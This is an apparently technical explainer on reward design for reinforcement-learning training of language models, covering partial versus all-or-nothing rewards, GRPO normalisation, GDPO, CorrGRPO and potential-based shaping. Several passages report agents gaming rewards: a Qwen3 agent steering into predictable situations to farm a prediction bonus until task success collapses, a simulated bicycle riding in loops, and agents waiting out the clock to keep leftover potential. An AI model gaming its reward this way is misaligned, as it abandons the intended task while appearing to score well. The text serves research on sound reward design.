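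This was one training run, which used the same judge for training and testing and had no comparison with a reward given only for meeting every criterion. It shows that a many-level reward can work, but not that it works better than an all-or-nothing one. The risk of a stall is also less serious here, because an answer that makes eight of ten relevant points is useful to a reader, whereas a program that passes eight of ten tests usually isn't.

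### A procedure for choosing

1. **Measure the rate of every reward level.** The sampling test described earlier gives the rate of full success. Use the same samples to count how often the starting model meets each requirement alone. If a batch will contain at least one or two full successes, try an all-or-nothing reward. Otherwise, consider partial credit alongside easier tasks and a better starting policy.
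2. **Check whether partial success leads to full success.** Compare how often the model meets the harder requirement in answers that meet the easier one and in answers that don't. Read some partial successes and ask whether a small change would complete them. If correct solutions are available, repeat Li and colleagues' test: make one small update with the partial reward and see whether those solutions become more likely.
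3. **Compare both rewards in short runs.** Use several runs of each, at equal cost. A reward that needs extra computation can look better than it is if the comparison counts only updates. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) examines a reward that scores each reasoning step by generating continuations from it, which used 91% of all generated tokens. On Qwen2.5-1.5B it led GRPO per update but ended 14.3 percentage points lower for the same number of tokens. Unit tests don't have this problem, since VeRPO's extra calculations took less than 0.02% of training time.
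4. **Track full success separately.** The average partial reward can rise without it. In one experiment in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), the average reward climbed to about 0.6 while the share of exactly correct answers stayed at 0%.

Short runs are biased toward partial credit, which tends to lead early, as it did in Li and colleagues' GRPO runs. A small early lead in the rate of full success is therefore not enough reason to choose partial credit. An all-or-nothing run that hasn't improved yet may only need more time, if its batches contain some successes.

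### A worked case

All the numbers in this example are illustrative. A model has to answer questions about company accounts with a correctly formatted table and the right total. The designer samples 64 answers to each of 500 questions:

| Answer | Share | Partial reward | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right format and right total | 0.2% | 1 | 1 |
| Right format only | 39.8% | 0.5 | 0 |
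| Right total only | 0.8% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Neither | 59.2% | 0 | 0 |

A batch of 1,024 answers will contain about two full successes, so an all-or-nothing reward provides a little training signal. With the partial reward, the average reward is 0.205, and every partial success has an advantage of 0.295. Answers with only the right format are 50 times as common as answers with only the right total, so the early updates will mostly teach formatting.

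Better formatting may not lead to full success. The total is right in 0.5% of well-formatted answers, compared with 1.3% of the others. In the samples, the model often goes straight to the table and skips the calculation, which may explain the difference. If every answer became well formatted and 0.5% still had the right total, full success would rise from 0.2% to 0.5%. But if training also made the model skip more calculations and fewer than 0.2% of answers had the right total, full success would be rarer than at the start.

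The designer then trains three models with each reward for 300 steps. With the partial reward, all three reach an average reward of about 0.49 and format 98% of their answers correctly, but only 0.1% of answers are fully correct. With the all-or-nothing reward, two of the three reach 4% fully correct answers and are still improving, while the third stays at 0.2%. If the designer compared only average rewards, 0.49 against at most 0.04, they would wrongly choose the partial reward.

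The designer should use the all-or-nothing reward with larger batches, so that fewer runs fail to start learning. Reducing the partial reward from 0.5 to 0.1 would help little with standard GRPO, because most groups would contain only failures and partial successes. When a group has only two distinct rewards, GRPO's normalization removes the effect of the gap between them.

If the starting rate of full success had been 0.001% instead, the partial reward would be worth using as a warm-up, together with some easier questions. The designer would watch the rate of full success and switch to the all-or-nothing reward once it passed about 0.1%, or one success per batch. If the model formatted nearly every answer correctly and full success still hadn't increased, more training on the partial reward probably wouldn't help, and the designer would then change the questions or the starting model.

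## How normalising rewards within a group changes their spacing

In the accounting example, cutting the partial reward from 0.5 to 0.1 would have had little effect, because standard GRPO normalises rewards within each group. Normalising keeps the relative spacing of rewards within a group but can erase the spacing between rewards in different groups.

### The arithmetic

For a group of G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, mean μ and standard deviation σ,

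advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − μ) / σ, where σ = √(Σ (rᵢ − μ)² / G).

The overall size of the rewards and any constant added to them cancel out, so the advantages depend only on the relative spacing of the rewards and on how many answers earned each one. Here are six groups of four:

| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.25 | 0.433 | -0.58, -0.58, -0.58, 1.73 |
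| 0, 0, 0, 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.00433 | -0.58, -0.58, -0.58, 1.73 |
| 0, 0, 0.8, 1 | 0.45 | 0.456 | -0.99, -0.99, 0.77, 1.21 |
| 0, 0, 0.2, 1 | 0.3 | 0.412 | -0.73, -0.73, -0.24, 1.70 |
| -1, 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | -1.67, 0.33, 0.33, 1.00 |
| -10, 0.5, 0.5, 1 | -2 | 4.62 | -1.73, 0.54, 0.54, 0.65 |

The first two rows have identical advantages, although the best answer's reward is a hundred times as large in the first. Code usually adds a small constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero, and *SAPD* (2026) shows that this shrinks the advantages if the rewards are close enough together. But the constant is commonly 0.000001, which is too small to matter for any difference in reward that a designer would set on purpose.

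In the next two rows, lowering the partial reward from 0.8 to 0.2 turns its advantage from positive to negative, so training suppresses partial success instead of reinforcing it. Subtracting the mean determines the sign, and the division doesn't change it. In a group with two failures, one partial success and one full success, partial success has a positive advantage only if it earns more than a third of the full reward.

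The last two rows show the effect of scoring failure more harshly. When a failure scores -1, full success gets three times the advantage of partial success. When a failure scores -10, it gets only 1.2 times as much, the same narrowing that slowed the coding example. Because of the division, the harsher score also lowers the advantage of full success, from 1.00 to 0.65, and raises that of partial success.

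Some code uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by G − 1 instead of G. For groups of four, this makes every advantage 13% smaller but doesn't change the ratios between them.

The bigger problem is that normalising hides how large the partial reward is in most groups. In the coding example, with groups of 8, about 77% of groups contain a partly correct program but no fully correct one, and 8% contain a fully correct one. The 77% have only two reward levels, so a partly correct program gets the same advantage whether its reward is 0.8 or -0.99. That advantage disappears only if the reward is exactly -1, the same as for a wrong program. Lowering the partial reward to discourage the model from settling for partly correct programs will therefore change the advantages in only a small share of groups.

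### A small reward when every attempt fails

The same arithmetic can turn a tiny supplementary reward into the whole training signal. Yu Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained Qwen3 models with GRPO on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation. Success earned 10 and failure 0, and an attempt could last 50 steps. To give the model more feedback, Wang had it predict features of its next observation, such as its location, and a simple rule checked the prediction. The extra reward at each step was

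λ × (prediction accuracy now − prediction accuracy at the previous step), with λ = 0.1.

The intermediate terms cancel over an attempt, so the extra rewards total at most 0.1, or 1% of the reward for success. This resembles potential-based shaping, which the next section covers, but that method's guarantee doesn't apply because the score depends on the policy's own predictions.

Suppose every attempt in a group fails. Let C be the task reward they share and sᵢ the total change in prediction accuracy in attempt i, with mean s̄ and standard deviation σₛ. Leaving aside other penalties, attempt i earns C + λsᵢ, so

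advantage = (C + λsᵢ − C − λs̄) / (λσₛ) = (sᵢ − s̄) / σₛ.

When every attempt in a group fails, normalising cancels the coefficient λ. If the four values of sᵢ are 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, the advantages are -1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, whether λ is 0.1 or 0.01. If the first attempt had succeeded and earned 10 more, the last attempt's lead over the middle two would be about 0.005 for λ = 0.1, instead of 1.41. At that λ, normalising therefore magnifies the prediction reward about 300 times more in the failed group than in the group with one success.

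The success rate of Wang's 4-billion-parameter model rose to about 34% and then fell to zero by training step 85. Its prediction accuracy reached 100%. The model had learned to use up all 50 steps in situations it could predict perfectly. This behaviour reinforces itself. A model that steers towards predictable situations succeeds less often, which produces more groups in which every attempt fails, and in those groups training rewards only prediction. Models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters collapsed too.

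A smaller coefficient didn't help. With λ at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the largest advantages in all-fail groups were between 7.2 and 9.1 with no trend, and final success was 0% or 1% each time. Changing how the algorithm handled the group did help. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter model, first averaged over the last six checks during training, then on a separate evaluation of 140 games:

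| Training method | Late in training | 140 games |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without the prediction reward | 49.5% | 42.9% |
| GRPO with it | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| With it, leaving out all-fail groups | 39.6% | 40.7% |
| With it, subtracting the mean but not dividing | 51.6% | 52.9% |
| Without it, subtracting the mean but not dividing | 52.6% | 57.9% |

Removing only the division took the model from total failure to about the level of ordinary GRPO. The last row shows that the prediction reward didn't help, since the model did at least as well without it. The division also has to be removed early. When Wang removed it from a run that had already collapsed, the results were still 0% at all 11 later checks.

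The cancellation of λ is simple algebra, but it holds only while differences in the small reward dominate the group, and the collapse had other causes too. Wang's code treats each step as a separate sample, so GRPO takes the mean and standard deviation over all the steps of all four attempts, up to 200 numbers. One number among 200 can lie as much as 14 standard deviations from the mean, while one among four can lie at most 1.5 away, using the sample standard deviation. This is why the advantages were so large. The limit of 0.1 on an attempt's total gave no protection because GRPO used only the changes from step to step, not the total. With one score per attempt, λ would still cancel, but the pressure would be weaker.

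The same pool included a penalty of 0.1 for invalid actions, and Wang didn't log how much each term contributed. If that penalty had dominated, λ would also have had no effect, so the λ sweep alone doesn't identify the cause. But the runs without the prediction reward had the same penalty and trained normally.

The design of the reward also mattered. When Wang replaced the prediction score with random noise of the same variance, success dropped to 23.4% but didn't collapse, presumably because the model had no way to increase a random reward. Collapse didn't require all-fail groups. On WebShop, a simulated online shop with continuous scores, the prediction reward cut success from 60.4% to 1.0%, and removing the division brought it back to 59.4%.

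Wang, an independent researcher working alone, tested one family of models with one prediction reward, mostly with one run per setting, and gave each run a quarter of the usual training budget. The main finding is still credible because the effect is large, recurs at three model sizes and matches the algebra. The timing of the collapse and the smaller differences between methods are much less certain.

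### When the reward is a sum of several parts

Many designers give separate rewards for correctness, format and length, add them up and let GRPO normalise the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026) shows how this loses information. Suppose a group has two answers, and each can earn 1 point for each of two requirements. If one answer meets neither, GRPO gives the other an advantage of 1 whether it meets one requirement or both.

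GDPO normalises each reward separately within the group and adds the results. It then normalises these sums over the whole batch so that the advantages don't grow with the number of rewards. In a group of two, an answer that beats the other on both requirements now gets twice the advantage of an answer that beats the other on a single requirement.

GDPO also favours answers that meet a requirement few others meet. Suppose two of four answers meet only an easy requirement, one meets only a hard one and the last meets neither. The first three have the same total, so GRPO gives each an advantage of 0.58. GDPO, before its batch step, gives 0.42 to the two that met the easy requirement and 0.73 to the one that met the hard one. This is useful when a model might settle for the easier half of a task. But if every answer meets exactly one of the two requirements, the normalised rewards cancel and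 every advantage is zero. Liu and colleagues cite a group of three such answers as a case where GDPO retains a signal, but their formula gives all three an advantage of zero.

In tool-calling experiments with five runs per method, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct reached an average accuracy of 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and its rate of correct formatting was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. In mathematics experiments with a limit of 4,000 tokens, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B scored 29.4% on AIME after training with GDPO and 23.1% after training with GRPO. The gap was smaller for larger models, and GRPO was slightly ahead on a few tests.

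Liu and colleagues also tried to make correctness matter more than length by reducing the weight of the length reward. Halving the weight barely changed how often the model exceeded the length limit, because the length reward was much easier to earn. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this raised the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of answers over the limit from 0.2% to 12.3%.

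GDPO's drawback is that it ignores the size of each reward. A format bonus of 0.01 counts as much as a correctness reward of 1 unless the designer applies weights after the normalisation, as Liu and colleagues recommend. Even with weights, a bad reward may still harm training. Wang tested a version of GDPO that capped the prediction reward's contribution at λ. Training didn't collapse, but the model won only 27.9% and 32.1% of the evaluation games in two runs, against 42.9% and 40.7% for GRPO without the prediction reward.

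Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, take the opposite approach and leave the total reward alone. They replace the standard deviation with a number that depends only on how the separate rewards vary together:

advantage = (total reward − group's mean total) / √(sum of all pairwise correlations between the rewards).

The sum includes each reward's correlation with itself, which is 1, and CorrGRPO excludes any reward that doesn't vary within the group. The divisor is √2 for two uncorrelated rewards and 2 for two perfectly correlated ones. In an example with three rewards, the third varies on a much larger scale than the others and accounts for 91% of the variance from which GRPO computes its divisor. GRPO's divisor is 3.94, while CorrGRPO's is 2.32.

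The difference between the methods is easiest to see with two answers. The table gives the advantage of the better one when the other earns nothing, using the population standard deviation and leaving out GDPO's batch step:

| What the better answer earns | GRPO | Mean only | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward of 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Two rewards of 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| One reward of 0.1 | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |

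GDPO distinguishes one achievement from two, but not a large reward from a small one. CorrGRPO keeps a reward of 0.1 small even when nothing else in the group varies, but it treats two rewards that move together as one piece of information. For any single group, CorrGRPO's update differs from GRPO's only in length, which changes which groups count most, while GDPO's can also differ in direction.

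In its own paper's tests, CorrGRPO trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on programming problems with seven rewards. The model then solved 24.1% of 228 new problems, compared with 15.8% after GRPO and 16.2% after GDPO. In tests of agents that must finish a task while resisting malicious instructions, CorrGRPO usually beat GRPO, though not for the largest model on the benchmark used in training. CorrGRPO also stops dividing by the size of the reward differences, so part of its gain may come from that change and not from the correlations. The main comparisons can't separate the two effects because they don't include a method that only subtracts the mean.

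The formula can also produce very large advantages when two rewards are perfectly opposed within a group, because the correlations then sum to zero and leave only the small constant in the divisor. If one answer in four gets a reward of 1 and the other three get a different reward of 0.5, the first answer's advantage is about 375 with the constant in the published code. Perfect opposition isn't unusual when each reward is given in full or not at all, so CorrGRPO's divisor should have a lower limit when opposed rewards differ in size.

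### Is the standard deviation worth keeping?

Dr. GRPO (2025), short for "GRPO Done Right", drops the division and only subtracts the mean. The objection behind it is that dividing gives extra weight to prompts that are very easy or very hard for the model. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out how much. With rewards of 0 and 1, k successes in a group of G and a standard deviation of σ = √(k(G − k))/G, the update from one prompt is

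- GRPO: σ × (average direction towards the successes − average direction towards the failures)
- Dr. GRPO: σ² × the same difference.

For large groups, σ is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. If the difference in directions has the same length for every prompt, the update for a prompt that the model solves 1% of the time is a fifth as large as the update for one it solves half the time under GRPO, and one twenty-fifth as large under Dr. GRPO.

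Dividing by σ therefore changes what training maximises. Dr. GRPO maximises the average success rate, while GRPO, for large groups, maximises the average of 2 arcsin(√p), where p is the success rate on a prompt. Under GRPO, raising the success rate on one prompt from 1% to 4% therefore counts about as much as raising it on another from 50% to 60%. This looks more like a benefit than a bias for exploration. When Bay and Yearick simulated training on 6,000 prompts, GRPO raised the success rate on the hardest ones while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. But the formula is symmetrical, so going from 96% to 99% counts as much as going from 1% to 4%, and some of the extra effort goes to prompts the model has nearly mastered.

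Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend dividing by the standard deviation on other grounds. They prove that the curvature of a prompt's expected reward, meaning how quickly its slope changes, is at most proportional to the variance p(1 − p). When the variance is low, the curvature is therefore low too, and a larger step is safe. Dividing by the standard deviation lengthens the step on these prompts, so it adjusts the step size automatically. Under their assumptions, GRPO has a better guaranteed rate of convergence than the same method without the division if the standard deviation, averaged over prompts and training steps, is below 0.4. The assumptions are strict: rewards of 0 and 1, one correct answer per prompt, exact gradients and, for standard GRPO, prompts that don't affect each other.

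The experiments support the idea within limits. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model and three runs per method, dividing gave a final accuracy of 87.1% on harder grade-school problems, against 84.2% without it. On a set of easy competition problems, it gave 58.3% against 54.1%. The methods performed equally well for the first 100 steps and separated once some prompts had become much easier than others. The difference disappeared when a 7-billion-parameter model trained on problems it could already mostly solve.

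The evidence so far comes from pass-or-fail rewards given by a reliable check. Evidence from noisy, continuous scores supports the opposite conclusion. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats each reward as true quality plus random error. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 0.2. If the true quality of the answers in a group has a standard deviation of 1, error makes up only 4% of the variance in rewards. If the answers are nearly equal, with a standard deviation of 0.05, error makes up 94%. GRPO scales the rewards in both groups to the same spread, so the second group moves the model as much as the first, even though its reward differences are mostly error.

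When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on ordinary chat prompts scored by a reward model, removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards raised the win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark from 48.7% to 52.6%, and on a set of creative-writing prompts from 61.1% to 68.1%. With a reward that also favoured variety, the average number of distinct answers rose from 3.35 to 5.49. On mathematics problems, where the reward was 0 or 1 with no noise, removing the division made little difference.

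Other papers also suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation causes problems when scores lie close together. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, with this division, the minimum noise in a prompt's gradient estimate is inversely proportional to the prompt's reward variance. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group scoring 0, 0.5 and 1 with one scoring 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, which GRPO normalises to the same values. In its experiment on open-ended answers, the reward rose faster and peaked higher without the division.

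When rewards are for stated probabilities, dividing by the group's standard deviation can also make the wrong answer optimal. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, two answers put it at 70% and 80%, and the reward is minus the squared error. If the event happens, the 80% answer scores -0.04 and the 70% answer scores -0.09. If it doesn't, they score -0.64 and -0.49. With only the mean subtracted, the 80% answer's advantage is 0.025 if the event happens and -0.075 if it doesn't. Its expected advantage is therefore -0.005, so training correctly favours the 70% answer. After division, the two advantages become 1 and -1, and the expected advantage is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Training now favours the 80% answer, and would likewise favour 90% over 80%.

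*AlphaBet* (2026) reports experiments that trained the model GLM-4.5-Air to forecast events, with and without the division. When rewards were divided, the model's probabilities became too extreme and its forecasting scores got steadily worse, although it picked the most likely outcome about as often.

Removing the division can be harmful. In the tool-calling experiments, Liu and colleagues also ran GRPO without it. Accuracy hardly changed, but the model never learned the required format, scoring 0% on it compared with 76.3% for standard GRPO. This is probably because the format reward ranged only from 0 to 1, while the correctness reward ranged from -3 to 3. In groups where only the format varied, the division had amplified the small format reward. The same amplification caused Wang's collapse, but here it helped because the designers wanted the model to learn the format.

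The choice may have no visible effect in short runs. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports training a 1-billion-parameter model on grade-school problems for 80 steps. The standard run ended at 52.6%, and two runs without the division ended at 52.9% and 54.4%, though those two also changed how the loss handled answer length.

### Matching the estimator to the reward levels

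Standard GRPO is a reasonable default for a single pass-or-fail reward from a reliable check. The size of the gap between the two reward levels has no effect, and the extra weight on hard prompts helps when success is rare. Dr. GRPO is the better choice if the goal is a high average success rate and the model can already solve most prompts some of the time.

If the designer has chosen three or more reward levels and the gaps between them matter, subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation is safer. For example, with levels of 0, 0.1 and 1 and groups of 8, a partial success among seven failures gets an advantage of 0.09, and a full success among seven failures gets 0.88. This keeps the intended ratio of 1 to 10 across groups. Subtracting only the mean also suits a success reward with a small supplement for each step, scores from a reward model or a judge, and rewards for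 stated probabilities.

When several requirements are of similar importance, GDPO preserves information about which ones an answer met that would be lost in a total. It needs rewards that are reliable and wanted for their own sake, with any weights applied after normalisation. If one requirement is much easier than the rest, rewarding it only when the harder one is met is likely to have more effect than adjusting its weight. CorrGRPO may suit rewards that largely overlap, such as "runs without crashing" and "passes every test", but the only evidence so far is from the paper that introduced it.

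Without division by the group's standard deviation, the overall size of the rewards matters again, so the learning rate and the KL weight may need retuning. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* multiplies all advantages by a fixed factor of 6. Dividing every group's advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch sets the size automatically and preserves spacing between groups within the batch. But if the entire batch fails, this magnifies small rewards just as GRPO does.

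A compromise is to keep GRPO's division but make the constant in the divisor much larger. With a constant of 0.1, the lone success in the first row of the opening table gets an advantage of 1.41, and the reward of 0.01 in the second row gets 0.07 instead of 1.73. This change is easy to add to existing code but has less experimental support than removing the division.

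## Using reward shaping to repair badly scaled rewards

Unlike normalisation, which only changes how the algorithm uses rewards, reward shaping changes what earns them. It adds a reward, usually for progress, to the task reward so that the agent gets feedback before its first success. However, the agent may learn to collect the added reward instead of doing the task.

### Potential-based shaping

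In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described a form of shaping that avoids this danger, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The designer gives every state a number Φ, its potential, which is a guess at how promising the state is. Each step then earns an extra

F = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state),

where γ is the discount factor. Moving to a more promising state usually earns something, and moving back costs something.

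Suppose an agent starts in cell 0 of a corridor and gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal in cell 4. The discount factor is 0.9, cells 0 to 3 have potentials of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and the goal, which ends the episode, has a potential of 0. On the direct route the agent earns:

| Step | Task reward | Added term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.9 × 0.25 − 0 = 0.225 | 0.225 |
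| Cell 1 to 2 | 0 | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Cell 2 to 3 | 0 | 0.9 × 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Cell 3 to goal | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 0.75 = -0.75 | 0.25 |

Every step now has a positive reward. But after discounting, the added terms are 0.225, 0.18, 0.142 and -0.547, so the last cancels the first three. If the agent first moves from cell 0 to cell 1 and back, it gains 0.225 and then loses 0.25, which is 0.225 after discounting, so the added terms for the detour also sum to zero.

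The terms cancel because each potential appears twice, once when the agent arrives in a state and once when it leaves. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the result for an episode of T steps:

shaped return = original return + γ^T × Φ(final state) − Φ(first state).

If the final potential is zero, shaping changes every policy's return from a given start state by the same amount, so it preserves the ranking of policies from that state. This holds even if the potentials are badly wrong. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can change the best policy in some environment.

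A simpler bonus can make it more rewarding for the agent never to reach the goal. If the agent earned an extra 0.5 for every step to the right and lost nothing for steps to the left, going straight to the goal would return 2.45, while shuttling between the first two cells forever would return 2.63. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) recounts how a simulated bicycle rider learned to ride in a loop to collect its shaping reward repeatedly instead of heading for its destination.

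### When the guarantee fails

The most common mistake is to leave a nonzero potential on the state where an episode ends. The agent then keeps γ^T × Φ(final state), and *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) points out that this amount depends on the agent's actions, because they affect where it finishes. Suppose the corridor's potentials are twice as large, there is no discounting, and the code sets the potential to zero at the goal but not when time runs out. An agent that waits in cell 3 until the time limit keeps 1.5, more than the 1 it would get for reaching the goal.

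The cancellation also requires every added term to reach the agent unchanged. If the potentials are 0, 1, 2 and 3, the reward on the last step is 1 − 3 = −2, which clipping at ±1 would change to −1. Shaping terms should therefore be added after any clipping.

A potential can change during training. Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the potentials still cancel if each step uses the old state's potential at the time the agent left it and the new state's potential at the time the agent reached it. But if the potential depends on the agent's own value estimates or policy, as Wang's prediction reward did, the guarantee doesn't carry over to the original task.

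Behboudian and colleagues found such an error in a published method, dynamic potential-based advice, which learns a potential for each state and action from an expert's advice. The shaping terms cancel except for the potential of the first state and action. Starting all potentials at zero doesn't remove this remainder, contrary to what the method's inventors had argued, because training moves the potentials away from zero before the agent uses them. The remainder differs between actions, so bad advice can change which action looks best. Behboudian and colleagues derived a correction, but good advice no longer sped up learning once it was applied.

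*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) claims that the guarantee holds even while a vision-language model keeps improving the potential during training. Bahrpeyma could not confirm this, because the method recalculates old rewards with new potentials and the published description doesn't make clear whether both potentials in each shaping term are updated together.

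### Size and offset in value-based learning

Much of the evidence on choosing potentials comes from value-based agents, which estimate the future return of each action (its Q-value) and mostly choose the action with the highest estimate. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003), Wiewiora proved that a Q-learning agent with shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped agent whose initial Q-values are higher by Φ(state). The two agents also behave identically if they choose actions by comparing Q-values within a state. So for a table of Q-values, the designer can use the potentials as starting estimates instead of shaping the rewards.

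A potential can help or hurt depending on the initial Q-values. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, show that the first update raises an action's Q-value only if the shaped reward is above (1 − γ) × the initial Q-value. If every step gives a reward of −1 and the initial Q-values are zero, adding a small reward for progress still leaves the total below zero, so the first update lowers the Q-values of even good actions.

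Making the potential larger doesn't solve this. In a task with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and with initial values of zero, potentials have to stay between 0 and 1. Shaping subtracts the previous state's potential on the final step, so a potential above 1 would make the reward for reaching the goal negative. Müller and Kudenko instead add the same constant to all potentials except those of final states. An offset of b/(γ − 1) adds b to the reward for every step that doesn't end the episode. With a reward of −1 per step and γ = 0.95, an offset of −20 cancels the penalty on those steps.

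In grid experiments with a reward only at the goal, Q-learning found the best route within 250,000 steps only when the offset matched the initial values. With a reward of −1 per step, the matching offset led some runs to succeed very quickly and others to fail. Final states keep a potential of zero, so ending an episode anywhere gave a bonus of about 20, and some agents kept returning to the place where time had once run out. DQN, a deep version of Q-learning, reliably solved Mountain Car, which gives a reward of −1 per step, only with offsets equivalent to adding 0 or 1 to each step's reward, and adding 1 worked best.

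The shaping term can also be negative for small improvements. In the corridor, an agent at a potential of 0.5 must increase its potential by more than 0.056 to earn a positive term, because discounting shrinks the next potential. Dividing the corridor into many small cells may therefore penalise every step forward. Potentials that grow exponentially towards the goal reduce this problem.

### What carries over to policy gradients

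The guarantee about the best policy applies to any algorithm, but it doesn't say whether training will find that policy. For plain REINFORCE, potential-based shaping leaves the average update exactly as it was. If final states have zero potential, the return from any step onward becomes

shaped return from step t = original return from step t − Φ(state at t).

The potential is therefore just a baseline that depends on the state. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) derives this without discounting, and it also holds when returns are discounted from each step. A potential can reduce or add noise, depending on how good it is, but it doesn't make progress towards the goal more likely on average. In the corridor, an agent that reaches cell 3 before time runs out gets the same total reward as one that never leaves cell 0.

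*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) makes the same point about episodes that miss the goal and deliberately keeps non-zero potentials on final states to speed up learning. This gives up the guarantee and turns the leftover potential into a partial reward for finishing near the goal, where learning may plateau.

Potential-based shaping can't repair the reward when a language model gets one score for a whole answer. The only state before the end is the prompt, so shaping subtracts the same number from every answer to that prompt, and GRPO cancels that number when it subtracts the group mean.

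Potential-based shaping can guide an actor-critic method such as PPO, which judges actions partly by its value function V. The one-step estimate of an action's advantage is

reward + γΦ(next) − Φ(current) + γV(next) − V(current).

This is the same as using an unshaped reward and the value function V + Φ. If V starts near zero, Φ acts as the initial value function, much as in Wiewiora's result. As V fits the shaped returns, it compensates for Φ, and the guidance fades by itself.

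How much guidance the agent gets depends on λ, which sets how many steps of future reward PPO's advantage estimate includes before relying on V. With an untrained V and no discounting, shaping adds a weighted average of upcoming potentials minus the current one. At λ = 0.95, the average covers roughly the next 20 steps, so an action that leads to better states gets credit before the agent has ever succeeded. At λ = 1, the average reduces to the potential at the end of the episode, which is zero, so the guidance disappears. Müller and Kudenko tested only value-based agents, so the benefit for policy gradients is supported more by this algebra than by direct evidence.

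### Shifting every reward

Subtracting a constant from every reward is a known way to make value-based agents explore. The estimates for actions the agent has tried soon fall below those for untried actions, which keep their initial values. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate then tries the untried actions one after another.

*On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2025) used reward shifting for an agent that sets the population size of an evolutionary search. The reward was the improvement in the solution minus the number of solutions evaluated. This penalty grows with population size, and the agent often got stuck always choosing the smallest population. Scaling the reward helped on small and medium problems. An adaptive shift also worked on larger ones and produced policies that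 beat a well-known rule derived from theory.

A policy-gradient agent keeps no estimate for each untried action, so shifting rewards down acts like the high baselines described earlier. It mostly favours actions that were already common, and a very rare action stays rare. GRPO or a trained value function cancels the shift anyway.

Müller and Kudenko warn that, for both kinds of agent, adding a constant to the reward at every step is equivalent to using a constant potential only if the final step is treated separately. Otherwise the constant can change the best policy, as it did for the robot and the door.

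### Learning or scheduling the added reward

If the designer doesn't know whether a shaping reward is any good, training can adjust its weight. Yujing Hu and colleagues (2020) do this with a reward that *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, writes as

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + z(s, a) × F(s, a),

where s is the state, a the action and F the shaping reward. The policy learns from r′, while an outer loop adjusts the weight z to improve the original reward r. This can turn down harmful advice, but the outer loop needs some variation in the original reward to tell what is harmful.

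Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2022), in *Exploration-Guided Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Rewards*, point out that two earlier methods that learn an added reward have nothing to learn it from if the agent never succeeds. Their method, EXPLORS, adds both a learned reward and a separate bonus for rarely visited states. The bonus gets the agent to its first successes, and the learned reward then favours actions that did better than average on the original task. They prove a benefit for a special family of chain-shaped environments and report good results in several environments with sparse or noisy rewards.

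Neither method guarantees that the best policy stays the same. Bahrpeyma classified 21 entries for additive shaping, and none of them both tuned the added reward by measured performance and preserved the best policies exactly.

A schedule is simpler than a learned weight. If the weight w on a potential changes in the middle of an episode, the added term has to be γ × w(next) × Φ(next) − w(now) × Φ(now). If the whole term is multiplied by the current weight instead, the terms no longer cancel. For example, if w falls from 1 to 0 while the agent is in cell 3, the agent keeps the shaping reward it received on the way there, because no later term subtracts it. Changing the weight only between episodes avoids the problem.

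Behboudian and colleagues let advice that isn't potential-based influence the choice of action directly. They reduce its weight to zero, so the final policy depends only on the task reward. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that reducing the weight on a fixed schedule wastes samples on bad advice and may drop good advice too soon.

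### Sparse first or dense first

*From Sparse to Dense* (Park, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared four schedules on robot-arm and 3D navigation tasks: a sparse reward throughout, a dense one throughout, and a switch in either direction. The dense reward added a potential based on distance to the goal. Switching from sparse to dense gave the highest success rates and needed the fewest samples. The algorithm doesn't set the potential to zero at final states, so the guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policy doesn't strictly apply. However, the potential is largest at the goal, so the leftover reward at least favours finishing near it.

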